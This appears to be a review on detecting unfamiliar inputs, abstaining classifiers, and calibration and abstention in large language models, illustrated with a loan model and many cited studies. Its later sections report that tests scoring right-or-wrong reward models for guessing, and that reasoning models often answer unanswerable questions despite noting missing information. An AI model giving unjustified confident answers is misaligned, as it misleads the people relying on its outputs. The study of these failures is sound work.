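Even the best average here leaves 40 percent of novel images undetected. FOLD's advantage also depends on its one adjustable setting. When Park and colleagues chose that setting from familiar images alone, FOLD's average AUROC was 0.862, the same as for nearest-neighbour distance. (Developers typically tune the older methods on novel images too.)

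*DCAC* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on an older ImageNet benchmark, with an AUROC of 0.964 and an FPR95 of 16 percent, compared with 0.828 and 65 percent for confidence. The method stores uncertain inputs as they arrive and lowers the logits of later inputs that resemble them. It therefore relies on a stream of similar novel inputs and would do little for a single strange loan application. The benchmark also includes Places and Textures. DCAC accepted only 29 percent of the Places images, so if the inspected sample was representative, it rejected at least half of those that contain a familiar object, and these wrong rejections lowered its measured error rate.

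A detector's ranking also depends on how the classifier was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same design and ImageNet training images but were trained by different methods. No detector was always best. The particular pairing of detector and network explained 21 percent of the variation in AUROC, more than the detector or the network did alone. Several leading detectors worked best on networks trained in the standard way, which their inventors had probably used to develop them. More accurate networks tended to allow better detection up to 76 percent accuracy, the level of the standard network. Above that, detection got slightly worse, since training methods that raise accuracy can also make familiar and novel images overlap more.

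Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared two network designs on smaller image sets. The energy score did well with a convolutional network on new classes close to the familiar ones, while distance-based scores did better on more remote classes. Other scores, including one based on gradients, did best with a vision transformer. They conclude that the features a network has learned matter more than how elaborate the score is. This conclusion partly agrees with that of Li and colleagues.

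Krumpl and colleagues also provide direct evidence on the criticism that detectors just measure doubt about the label. They compared novel images with familiar images that the network had labelled correctly, then with familiar images it had got wrong. The AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.677 for confidence, as the criticism predicts, but only from 0.891 to 0.840 for nearest-neighbour distance. GRAM, a 2020 method that checks feature statistics at many layers of the network, scored 0.897 both times. The criticism therefore fits confidence well, but these results show that some detectors measure something other than label doubt.

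### When detection can be learned

Theory helps to explain why detectors work on some novel inputs and fail on others. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends an earlier conference paper, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). It calls detection learnable for a collection of paired familiar and novel populations if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable performance for every pair as the data grow.

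Detection isn't learnable without restrictions on which pairs of familiar and novel populations can occur. If the two populations overlap, the right decision in the overlap depends on how common novel inputs are there, and familiar data can't show that. Even for populations that don't overlap, Fang and colleagues prove that fully connected networks can learn detection across all such pairs only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They also find more favourable conditions, such as when novel images differ clearly from the training data in both subject and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

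Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that a detector can learn to recognise novel inputs if every one is more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar input. The detector accepts everything within τ of a training example and flags the rest, which is nearest-neighbour detection with a fixed radius. It never accepts a novel input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the training data grow. The argument fails if the two populations don't overlap but can come arbitrarily close, because an input between any two training examples could then come from either population. Cats and dogs have this problem in the three-class network's feature space.

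The guarantee can require an enormous amount of data. For the loan model with τ = 1, take the square that runs from −3 to 3 on both features and divide it into cells small enough that any two applicants in the same cell are within 1 unit of each other. This takes 81 cells, and a few thousand loans would cover most of the cells where applicants are common. With ten features, it takes about 6 trillion cells. Real applicants would occupy only a tiny fraction of them, which is one reason practice can be easier than the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri likewise suggest that detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties.

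### Flagging an input and labelling it

Under covariate shift, flagging an input as unfamiliar can stop a classifier that would have labelled it correctly. Li and colleagues point out that developers design networks to give the same output when an object moves or the picture gets noisier. Using those outputs to detect such changes works against that design.

One of their tests shows how the two goals can conflict. They gave sentence pairs based on image captions to a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual threshold, output-based scores accepted at least 95 percent of the pairs, which they count as missed detections. But the task and its three labels hadn't changed. Whether accepting the pairs was a mistake depends on how accurately the model labelled them, which FPR95 doesn't measure.

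Detecting that scans have changed requires a different score from finding the scans a classifier got wrong. Suppose a hospital's new scanner produces darker images, and its classifier labels 900 of the first 1,000 correctly. A detector that recognises every dark image has a perfect AUROC, but it flags all 1,000 scans, so doctors have to review 900 correct labels to find the 100 wrong ones. GRAM, which consistently recognised new classes, was no better than chance at finding a network's mistakes on familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.50. Plain confidence scored 0.85 on that task.

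## When should a classifier decline to decide?

A lender that doubts its model's label can send the application to a loan officer. Reviews take time and money, so this is worthwhile only when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of a review.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a right one costs nothing and abstaining costs c. If the top-ranked class has probability p, giving that label costs 1 − p on average. Abstaining is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than c, so the classifier should abstain when

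p < 1 − c

C. K. Chow developed this rule for character-recognition machines in papers from 1957 and 1970. It picks the option with the lower expected loss for every input, so no other rule has a lower expected loss overall. But this reasoning requires p to be the true probability, and a classifier supplies only its own confidence.

The penalty c for referring a case should include the reviewer's mistakes as well as the reviewer's time. If loan officers are wrong about 6 percent of referred applications, and the time spent on each review counts as 4 percent of a mistake, then c is 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.1, and the model should decide only when its confidence is at least 0.9.

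| Applicant | Confidence | Expected cost of deciding | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 | Refer | Decide |
| Borderline (0.5, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | Refer | Refer |
| Novel (8, 2) | 0.999 | 0.001 | Decide | Decide |

At c = 0.1, a loan officer reviews the ordinary and borderline applicants, and the model approves the novel one automatically. Lowering c doesn't fix this, because the novel applicant gets a review only if c is below 0.001, and at that level every familiar applicant gets one too.

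Chow's rule abstains on ambiguous inputs, so it catches a novel input only if that input falls near the boundary. The applicant at (4, 8), with high income and very high debt, gets a review because that point is near the boundary. The lender needs a second test that measures novelty, such as distance from past applicants, to catch the applicant at (8, 2).

When the two kinds of error have different costs, the single threshold becomes two. Suppose a default costs 4, refusing a good borrower costs 1, and a review costs 0.4. If p is now the probability of repayment, approving costs 4(1 − p) on average and refusing costs p. A review is cheapest when p is between 0.4 and 0.9. The result for the three applicants is the same as at c = 0.1.

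### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Many organisations can't quantify the harm of a mistake but can name an error rate they would tolerate. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) therefore uses two measures. Coverage is the share of cases the classifier labels, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve.

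The four points below are from the loan model's curve, assuming that the model is calibrated and that both features are normally distributed and uncorrelated.

| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 7% |

With only two features, the model's confidence rarely reaches the 0.9 threshold, so 95 percent of applicants go to a loan officer. A lender who saw this curve might collect more features before automating any decisions.

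The true curve is unknown, and a threshold that looks good on a small sample may owe that to luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm allows for this. It takes a labelled calibration set, tries a threshold, and counts the m cases above it and the k mistakes among them. It then finds the error rate b at which k or fewer mistakes would occur with only a small probability δ:

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(m, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(m−j) = δ

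If 100 accepted cases contain no mistakes and δ is 0.05, b is 3 percent, so 100 cases are too few to guarantee an error rate of 1 percent or less. The algorithm raises the threshold if b is above the target and lowers it if b is below, halving the search range each time. With 5,000 calibration cases it tries 13 thresholds, and it divides δ by 13 because each try is another chance for b to fall below the true error rate by luck.

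Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this to a CIFAR-10 network that was right about 93.5 percent of the time, with δ set to 0.001. For a target error of 1 percent, the network labelled 79 percent of new test images and got 0.9 percent of those wrong. For a target of 5 percent, it labelled 96 percent and got 4.9 percent of those wrong. The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores aren't accurate probabilities or rank cases badly, though bad ranking lowers coverage.

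The guarantee holds only if future cases come from the same population as the calibration set. Suppose a lender has certified a 5 percent limit and the model decides 1,000 familiar applications a month, 40 of them wrongly. Then 100 people like the novel applicant apply. All of them clear the threshold, and the model gets half of them wrong. It has made 90 mistakes in 1,100 decisions, or about 8 percent, and the procedure gives the lender no warning.

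Raising the threshold would make the results worse. No familiar applicant has a confidence above 0.99, so a threshold of 0.995 would leave only the novel applicants, with an error rate of 50 percent. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if, for any two confidence levels, accuracy on the cases between them is no higher than accuracy on the cases above both.

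Doku found violations of this condition in film ratings. Using the number of past ratings as the confidence score worked well when the problem was too little data. But a customer with many past ratings can still have changed, and when the test ratings came from a later period than the training ratings, raising the threshold reduced accuracy at three steps, as many as when the system abstained at random. With scores based on ensemble disagreement or on how recent the data were, accuracy fell at one or two steps.

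### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives each case a set of labels with a guaranteed chance of including the right one. In the simplest version, the lender takes 99 past loans that the model didn't train on and scores each as one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. The 90th smallest of these scores is the cutoff. A new applicant's set contains every label whose score is no higher than the cutoff.

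The guarantee follows from counting. If the new applicant comes from the same population as the 99 others, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right label. The guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated.

With a large calibration set, the loan model's cutoff is about 0.32, so each applicant's prediction set includes every label with at least that probability. The borderline applicant's set contains both "repay" and "default", so the lender should abstain. The ordinary applicant's set contains only "repay".

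A 90 percent guarantee covers all applicants, including those the model doesn't decide automatically. About 51 percent of the loan model's applicants get both labels, and a set with both can't be wrong. All the errors therefore fall on the 49 percent who are decided automatically, and the model is wrong about roughly 20 percent of them. A lender who wants to limit these mistakes has to directly control selective risk, the error rate among automatic decisions.

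The novel applicant also gets a set containing only "repay". The counting argument doesn't apply to this person, because someone from a different population isn't equally likely to take each place in the ranking. Doku's literature review describes conformal methods that can often restore the guarantee under drift by changing how they calibrate. Some keep adjusting the cutoff as outcomes come in, which is difficult for a lender who may wait years to learn whether a loan was repaid.

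### Separate limits for each class

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a rare class. If 95 percent of applicants repay, a model that approves everyone meets a 5 percent error limit without ever abstaining, but it is wrong about every applicant who defaults.

*Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) sets a separate error limit for each class. The method learns one region of inputs for each label. With 5 percent limits, each region must contain at least 95 percent of its class. The classifier abstains where the two regions overlap, much as it would when a conformal set contains both labels. Training makes this overlap as small as possible.

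The table shows how often it abstained with both limits at 5 percent, compared with an older method that puts thresholds on estimated class probabilities.

| Task | Older method abstains | New method abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy or diseased spines | 35% | 26% |
| Two kinds of particle shower seen by a telescope | 60% | 43% |
| Nasal or oral vowels | 56% | 45% |
| Two operating conditions of an electric motor | 28% | 2% |

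The new method's average errors were between 4.2 and 5.5 percent, so some slightly exceeded the limit. The spine test used only 93 patients, and the difference there was no larger than the variation between runs. On the telescope and vowel tasks, controlling both errors required abstaining on more than 40 percent of cases.

Each limit applies to a whole class, including the cases the classifier abstains on. If it abstains on half of all defaulters, a 5 percent limit lets it mislabel 10 percent of the defaulters it does decide on. The limits are also less precise for classes with few examples, so a lender with 50 past defaults can't closely control errors on defaulters, however many repaid loans it has.

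Separate error limits for defaulters and repayers can hold even when a change in the share of defaulters alters the overall error rate. If a recession doubled that share but the features within each group stayed the same, both limits would still hold. They would fail if a new kind of defaulter appeared.

### Combining ambiguity and novelty in one rule

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend Chow's argument to a mixture of familiar and novel inputs. Let p_in(x) be the density of familiar inputs at x and p_out(x) the density of novel ones. A mistake on a familiar input costs 1 and abstaining on one costs c. Labelling a novel input costs a, a figure that also reflects how common novel inputs are. At a given x, deciding costs p_in(x) × (1 − p) + a × p_out(x), and abstaining costs c × p_in(x). Dividing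 both by p_in(x) gives the best rule, which is to abstain when

(1 − p) + a × p_out(x) / p_in(x) > c

If there are no novel inputs, the second term disappears, leaving Chow's rule. Otherwise, an input can be so unlike the familiar ones that the classifier should abstain however confident it is.

To apply the rule, the lender has to guess where novel applicants might appear. Suppose it assumes they are spread evenly between −10 and 10 on both features, they make up about 1 percent of applications, and labelling one is as bad as any other mistake. Then *a* is about 0.01. The table uses *c* = 0.3.

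| Applicant | 1 − confidence | Novelty term | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (1, 0) | 0.27 | 0.0003 | Decide |
| Borderline (0.5, 1) | 0.50 | 0.0003 | Refer |
| Best familiar (3, −3) | 0.01 | 1.3 | Refer |
| Novel (8, 2) | 0.001 | 92 billion | Refer |

The model now decides on the ordinary applicant and refers both the borderline and the novel one, which no value of c in Chow's rule could achieve. It also refers the most promising familiar applicant, because that applicant is at the edge of the data, where there are few past loans.

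p_out is hard to estimate because the lender has never seen the novel applicants. Narasimhan and colleagues offer two solutions. A developer with only familiar data can use an existing novelty score in place of the density ratio. A developer who also has an unlabelled sample from actual use, containing both familiar and novel inputs, can train a network to distinguish that sample from the training data and estimate the ratio from the network's output.

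The tests compared confidence alone with the combined rule on streams in which half the images were novel, and averaged the combined cost over all rates of abstention (lower is better). For an ImageNet network shown celebrity portraits, confidence alone scored 0.241 and the combined rule 0.145. On close-up textures, the combined rule did worse, 0.252 against 0.220. With a different novelty score, it did worse than confidence alone on all eight sets of novel images. The formula is the best way to combine two accurate quantities, but a poor estimate of one can make the result worse.

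Unlabelled samples from actual use often helped more when their novel images resembled those that came later, but not always. When a CIFAR-100 network was given images of house numbers, confidence scored 0.307 (lower is better). The combined rule scored 0.221 when the novel images in the developer's sample were also house numbers, and 0.289 and 0.315 when they came from two general collections. For photographs of places, the combined rule scored 0.199 with a sample that contained such photographs, but 0.182 with one of the general collections.

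When there are no novel inputs, a distance score can only add noise to the rule. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, measured this effect on a CIFAR-10 network that was right 92.9 percent of the time. The study compared confidence with the distance from an image's features to the average for its predicted class, and with a fitted combination of confidence, entropy (how evenly the probabilities are spread) and distance. It set thresholds with the same kind of binomial bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv used, with a target error of 5 percent.

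| Score | AUROC for finding mistakes | Coverage, 250 calibration images | Coverage, 1,000 calibration images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.923 | 71% | 85% |
| Distance | 0.822 | None certified | 62% |
| All three | 0.881 | None certified | 81% |

Adding distance made the ranking worse where it mattered most. The half of the images ranked most reliable contained 8 mistakes when ranked by confidence alone and 34 when ranked by the combined score. Gogulapati suggests that, in the fitted sum, noise in the distances reordered images on which the network was rightly confident, but did not test this. The study used one training run, a simple distance measure and only familiar images, so it doesn't show how distance would perform under shift. Instead of blending the scores, a lender could keep a separate threshold for each and set the one for distance so high that it affects only very unusual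 applicants.

Developers already build classifiers that abstain on the most unfamiliar inputs and label everything else. In *Unified uncertainty calibration*, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023) object that this approach ignores ambiguity and treats each abstention as completely certain. Their alternative gives the classifier an extra class for abstaining and needs no novel data. They relabel the 5 percent of calibration inputs with the highest novelty scores as "abstain", then fit a curve that turns the novelty score into a logit for the extra class. The softmax function then weighs this logit against those of the ordinary classes.

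With nearest-neighbour distance as the novelty score, this cut the error on NINCO, the hand-checked set of new classes, by 5 percentage points, but the error was still around 70 percent. It raised the error on distorted photographs of familiar classes by 1 point. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also identify a region where it can do worse than a plain novelty threshold. Inputs in this region are far from the data, but their class logit is higher than their abstention logit, so the classifier labels them. The novel applicant could be in this region. They note that for a two-class linear model, the region stays bounded if the novelty score grows faster than the logits.

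### A guarantee for any shift

The guarantees so far depend on future cases resembling past ones. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) drops that requirement and allows future inputs to come from any population, even one chosen by an adversary. No fixed threshold could handle this, because a spammer who finds one message the filter mislabels can send it a million times. The learner therefore also receives an unlabeled batch of the new inputs before it decides where to abstain.

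PQ learning is named after the training population P and the new population Q. It requires that, with high probability, the classifier mislabels only a small share of Q and abstains on only a small share of P. Rejectron is an algorithm for PQ learning.

1. Train a classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the same family of rules for one that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
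3. Abstain wherever the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no rule in the family disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new inputs still being labelled.

This works because the true rule is in the family and agrees with h on the training examples, which h fits perfectly. If h were still mislabelling more than a share ε of the new inputs, the search could pick the true rule, and the algorithm would continue. Each round removes more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. Rejectron never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on other inputs from P.

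Suppose repayment followed a fixed rule exactly, and 5 percent of new applications resembled the novel applicant's. If the family contains only straight boundaries, every rule that fits a large set of past loans will probably predict that these people repay. Rejectron then approves them, and its guarantee assumes that the true boundary is straight. If the family also contains rules that bend above an income of 3, one of them can fit every past loan and predict default at an income of 8. With ε at 2 percent, Rejectron finds such a rule and abstains on the whole group. It might still label a single strange application among thousands, since one case is far below ε.

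A richer family catches more kinds of novelty but needs more data. The bound on errors grows with the family's VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that is 3 for straight boundaries on two features. With 10,000 past loans and 10,000 new applications, the theorem guarantees only that the model mislabels at most 32 percent of new applicants, with 95 percent confidence. With a million of each, the limit is under 4 percent. These are worst-case bounds, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families no method can do fundamentally better. Halving the error takes about four times as much data, compared with about twice as much in ordinary learning without noise or shift.

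The price in coverage depends on how far the population has moved:

abstention rate on Q ≤ abstention rate on P + total variation distance between P and Q

Total variation distance is 0 for identical populations and 1 for populations that don't overlap. If a tenth of new applicants come from a region with no past loans and the rest are like past applicants, the distance is about 0.1, so the model may abstain on about another 10 percent of cases. If the populations don't overlap, it may abstain on everyone. The error guarantee counts mistakes as a share of all new cases, including those the model doesn't decide. A classifier that mislabels 4 percent of all new cases but decides only 10 percent of them is wrong in 40 percent of its decisions.

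PQ learning still assumes that the rule linking inputs to labels doesn't change, so its guarantee doesn't cover a recession in which people with the same income and debt start to default. It also assumes that the labels are nearly free of noise. If even the best rule in the family has an error rate of η, the combined rate of errors and abstentions can't in general fall below a level proportional to √η. For η = 0.04 the square root is 0.2, and the loan model's error rate is 0.31, so PQ learning suits tasks with clear-cut labels much better than lending.

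Goldwasser and colleagues also advise against using the method to classify people when the training data underrepresent some of them, because it would abstain mostly on those people. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions, such as driving, where the system stops as soon as competing rules disagree.

### A distance rule tested on leukaemia patients

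*Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (Legrand, Mimoun and colleagues, 2026) tests a novelty rule on shifts that occurred in a hospital. Flow cytometry measures the light that individual cells scatter and emit after staining. The classifier uses these measurements from bone marrow to predict whether a patient with acute myeloid leukaemia has an NPM1 gene mutation. Whether the mutation is present affects early treatment, but the molecular test for it can take weeks.

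The researchers trained the classifier on 172 patients from 2019 and 2020, then applied it to two other groups. One had 156 patients the hospital tested between 2013 and 2018 with the same protocol. The other had 242 patients whose samples went through a different protocol with different dyes. For each patient, the rule summarises 1,000 cells as a probability distribution, measures its distance from the distribution of the training cells, and abstains if that distance is above a threshold. They set the threshold on a random fifth of these patients, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times.

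| | Different dyes | Earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 79% | 84% |
| Correct predictions kept | about 60% | over 95% |
| Wrong predictions kept | about 20% | over 95% |

By these figures, the classifier decided about half the cases among patients with different dyes and was right in about 92 percent of them. But roughly two thirds of the predictions it withheld were also correct. The rule had almost no effect for the patients from earlier years. Their samples looked like the training data, so distance couldn't reveal whatever caused the classifier's errors on them. Legrand and colleagues conclude that distance should be combined with the classifier's confidence and with quality checks in a larger system, but the study didn't test such a combination.

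The threshold was also easier to choose than it would be in practice, because the researchers tuned it on labelled patients from the shifted groups. A hospital that had just changed its dyes would have no labelled patients from after the change, and would need molecular test results for about 80 of them before it could set a threshold the same way.

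## How do large language models behave as classifiers?

The classifiers in earlier sections learned a fixed list of classes from labelled examples. A large language model instead learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and the user names the classes in the prompt. A lender with no past loans could describe an applicant in a few sentences and ask whether this person will repay. The model still computes a logit for each token and applies softmax, so it still has a confidence, but there are three ways to read that confidence, and they can give different results.

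### Token probabilities, stated numbers and repeated answers

The most direct way to get a probability from the model is to use its token probabilities. The lender lists "A: will repay" and "B: will default" and looks at the model's probabilities for the next token. Suppose A gets 0.56 and B gets 0.14. Dividing 0.56 by their total, 0.70, gives a repayment probability of 0.80. Language models tend to favour certain positions in a list, so Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, ask again with the options swapped and average the results. If the swapped order gives a repayment probability of 0.70, the average is 0.75.

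For longer lists of options, *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) numbers each option in brackets and begins the model's reply with an opening bracket. An option's score is the log-probability of its number followed by a closing bracket, which keeps option 1 distinct from option 12. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

The lender can also ask the model to write down a probability, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 40 of 50 replies mean "repay", the confidence is 0.80. Counting meanings is especially useful for open questions, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different tokens. The count depends on the temperature used to generate the replies. Near zero, the model gives almost the same reply every time, however doubtful the answer is. (This agreement differs from self-consistency as defined earlier,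 which compares models trained on different samples.)

### Predicting income from census records

Cruz and colleagues compared token probabilities with stated numbers for 17 models. The main task was to predict from ten facts about a US resident whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The test set had 160,000 people from the 2018 census survey. The language models had no training on the task, while logistic regression and XGBoost were trained on 1.5 million records.

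Most tests of language models use questions with one right answer, so an accurate model should be confident. But ten facts about a person don't determine their income, so a calibrated model often has to report probabilities well away from 0 and 1. In the table, a base model has only been pretrained on text, and a tuned model has been trained further to follow instructions. AUROC here measures how well the scores separate high earners from everyone else.

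| Model | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated number | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression | 0.03 | – | 0.79 | – |
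| XGBoost | 0.00 | – | 0.90 | – |

These language models ranked people better than logistic regression did, but their probabilities were far less accurate. Token probabilities clustered around 0.5 in the base models and near 0 and 1 in the tuned models. For Llama 3 70B, average confidence was 7 points below accuracy before tuning and 22 points above it afterwards, while the AUROC stayed at 0.86. For most tuned models, the probabilities they stated in their answers were better calibrated than their token probabilities but ranked people slightly less well.

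Cruz and colleagues found that at least one model was well calibrated on each of five census tasks, but it was a different model each time. A lender would therefore need some actual outcomes to find out which model to trust. In the same study, the tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores 0.17 lower on average than it gave Asian people with the same actual chance of a high income. Most other models showed smaller differences.

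Content moderation probably has the same problem, since probabilities that cluster near 0 and 1 would hide a 60–40 split among moderators. This is an inference, because the census study compared models with people's incomes, not with the spread of people's judgments. Asking the model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either, because people could be evenly split even if the model gives the same answer fifty times.

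### How pretraining produces calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why base models can be calibrated without being trained for it. Suppose a model assigns a 70 percent probability to one answer for each of a set of questions, but those answers are right only 60 percent of the time. Lowering the probability to 60 percent would reduce the average cross-entropy loss on those questions by about 0.02. Pretraining minimises this loss, so the model should learn to make this adjustment if it is easy to learn.

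A language model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as its final answer, it has to adjust the probabilities for its first token, before it has produced an answer. It can do this only if it can predict from the question alone which answers it will give and how often. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds the easy adjustments, though they cite partial proofs for this.

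Over 650 experiments tested the theory on trivia and maths questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered every question 50 times, and agreement among the answers served as its confidence. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even the smallest.

Many tuned models were overconfident, and a comparison using Mistral 7B helps isolate the cause. The model stayed fairly well calibrated when it was fine-tuned on example answers with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. Its calibration became much worse when it was then trained to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, also gives no general reason to expect calibration.

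Step-by-step reasoning also weakened calibration, but on maths it made base models underconfident. A model that has to work through a problem can't predict its final answer from the question alone, so the calibration mechanism fails. On school maths problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead. If 30 of the 50 answers agree on the correct result, the confidence is 0.60, and a user with a threshold of 0.8 would discard it.

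The census results seem to conflict with this, since base models were miscalibrated even without reasoning. This may be because Nakkiran and colleagues put five worked examples in each prompt, while Cruz and colleagues put none. The theory also applies only to questions like those in the pretraining text, which may include few census records followed by lettered options. Neither study tested whether these differences explain the conflict.

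### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

A calibrated base model can still state many falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) proves this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthday statements in a large training set concern people whose birthday appears only once, a calibrated base model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead.

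Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage language models from saying "I don't know." When a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability p of being right earns p on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Suppose a model is certain to get 60 of 100 questions right and has a 20 percent chance on each of the others. It scores 68 on average if it guesses on the other 40, and 60 if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

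"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question should tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.8 the penalty is 4, so a wrong answer loses four times what a right answer gains, the same ratio that gave the lender its threshold of 0.8. Each doubtful guess in the example would lose 3 points on average (0.2 − 4 × 0.8 = −3), so the model would score 60 points if it abstained on all 40 doubtful questions and an average of −60 if it guessed on them.

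Stating the threshold in the question lets one model do well at every threshold. When the penalty is unstated, developers have to choose between answering more questions and making fewer mistakes. The argument shows that guessing maximises the score on most tests, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing by actual models results from developers pursuing those scores.

### Training with a reward for calibrated confidence

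The reward used in training can create the same incentive. Developers often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with 1 point for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model also write down a confidence q, and they subtract a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one

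If an answer has probability p of being right, the model maximizes its average reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, which gives an average reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A logarithmic penalty lacks this property, because an answer with a 50 percent chance of being right gets −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0.

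Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was trained on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples, one or both of the needed paragraphs were missing. The last two columns show averages over six other sets of questions, on subjects such as trivia, maths and science.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
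|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward lowered calibration error on the training task, but only because accuracy rose. The trained model had 63 percent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have had by stating 100 percent confidence every time. Its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and on unfamiliar tasks its calibration was worse than the base model's. The calibration reward did much better on both the training task and unfamiliar tasks, but its calibration error of 0.21 on the latter is still too large for a lender to rely on the model's confidence.

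### Questions that have no answer

Sometimes no answer is justified, however capable the model is. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. One question gives a medicine's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but omits the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, concern something nobody knows, or depend on personal opinion. A response counted as abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or declined to answer.

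No model did well throughout, and Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, were compared with the models they were built from, and on average they abstained 24 percent less often when they should have. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable maths questions, but didn't improve its abstention and sometimes made it worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

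The models' reasoning often mentioned the missing information, but the final answer didn't reflect it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but don't abstain when it can't. A prompt describing when to abstain helped, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

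These results date from the GPT-4o and o1 generation, and the 24 percent figure comes from two models. An automated judge classified the responses. It agreed with human labels 88 percent of the time on a sample from two models without reasoning training, so small differences between models mean little.

A developer with access to a model's internal activity can use some of the uncertainty that its answers don't show. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to predict, at every token, whether the final answer would be right. The system stops as soon as this probability falls below the value of abstaining, which applies Chow's rule at each token. On olympiad maths problems, Phi-3 was right 16 percent of the time. When the system abstained on 90 percent of attempts, the rest were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for other methods.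 For Qwen2.5, accuracy rose from 43 to 91 percent, compared with 75 percent for the best alternative.

### What counts as unfamiliar to a language model

The lender can check that nobody in its data had an income above 3. Most users of a language model can't make a similar check, because developers rarely publish the training text and it is too large to inspect by hand. For example, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the riddle "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in training text and so mislead some models, but it is well known and could also be common there. Events after the training text was collected are more clearly unfamiliar, and AbstentionBench includes questions whose answers have changed since then.

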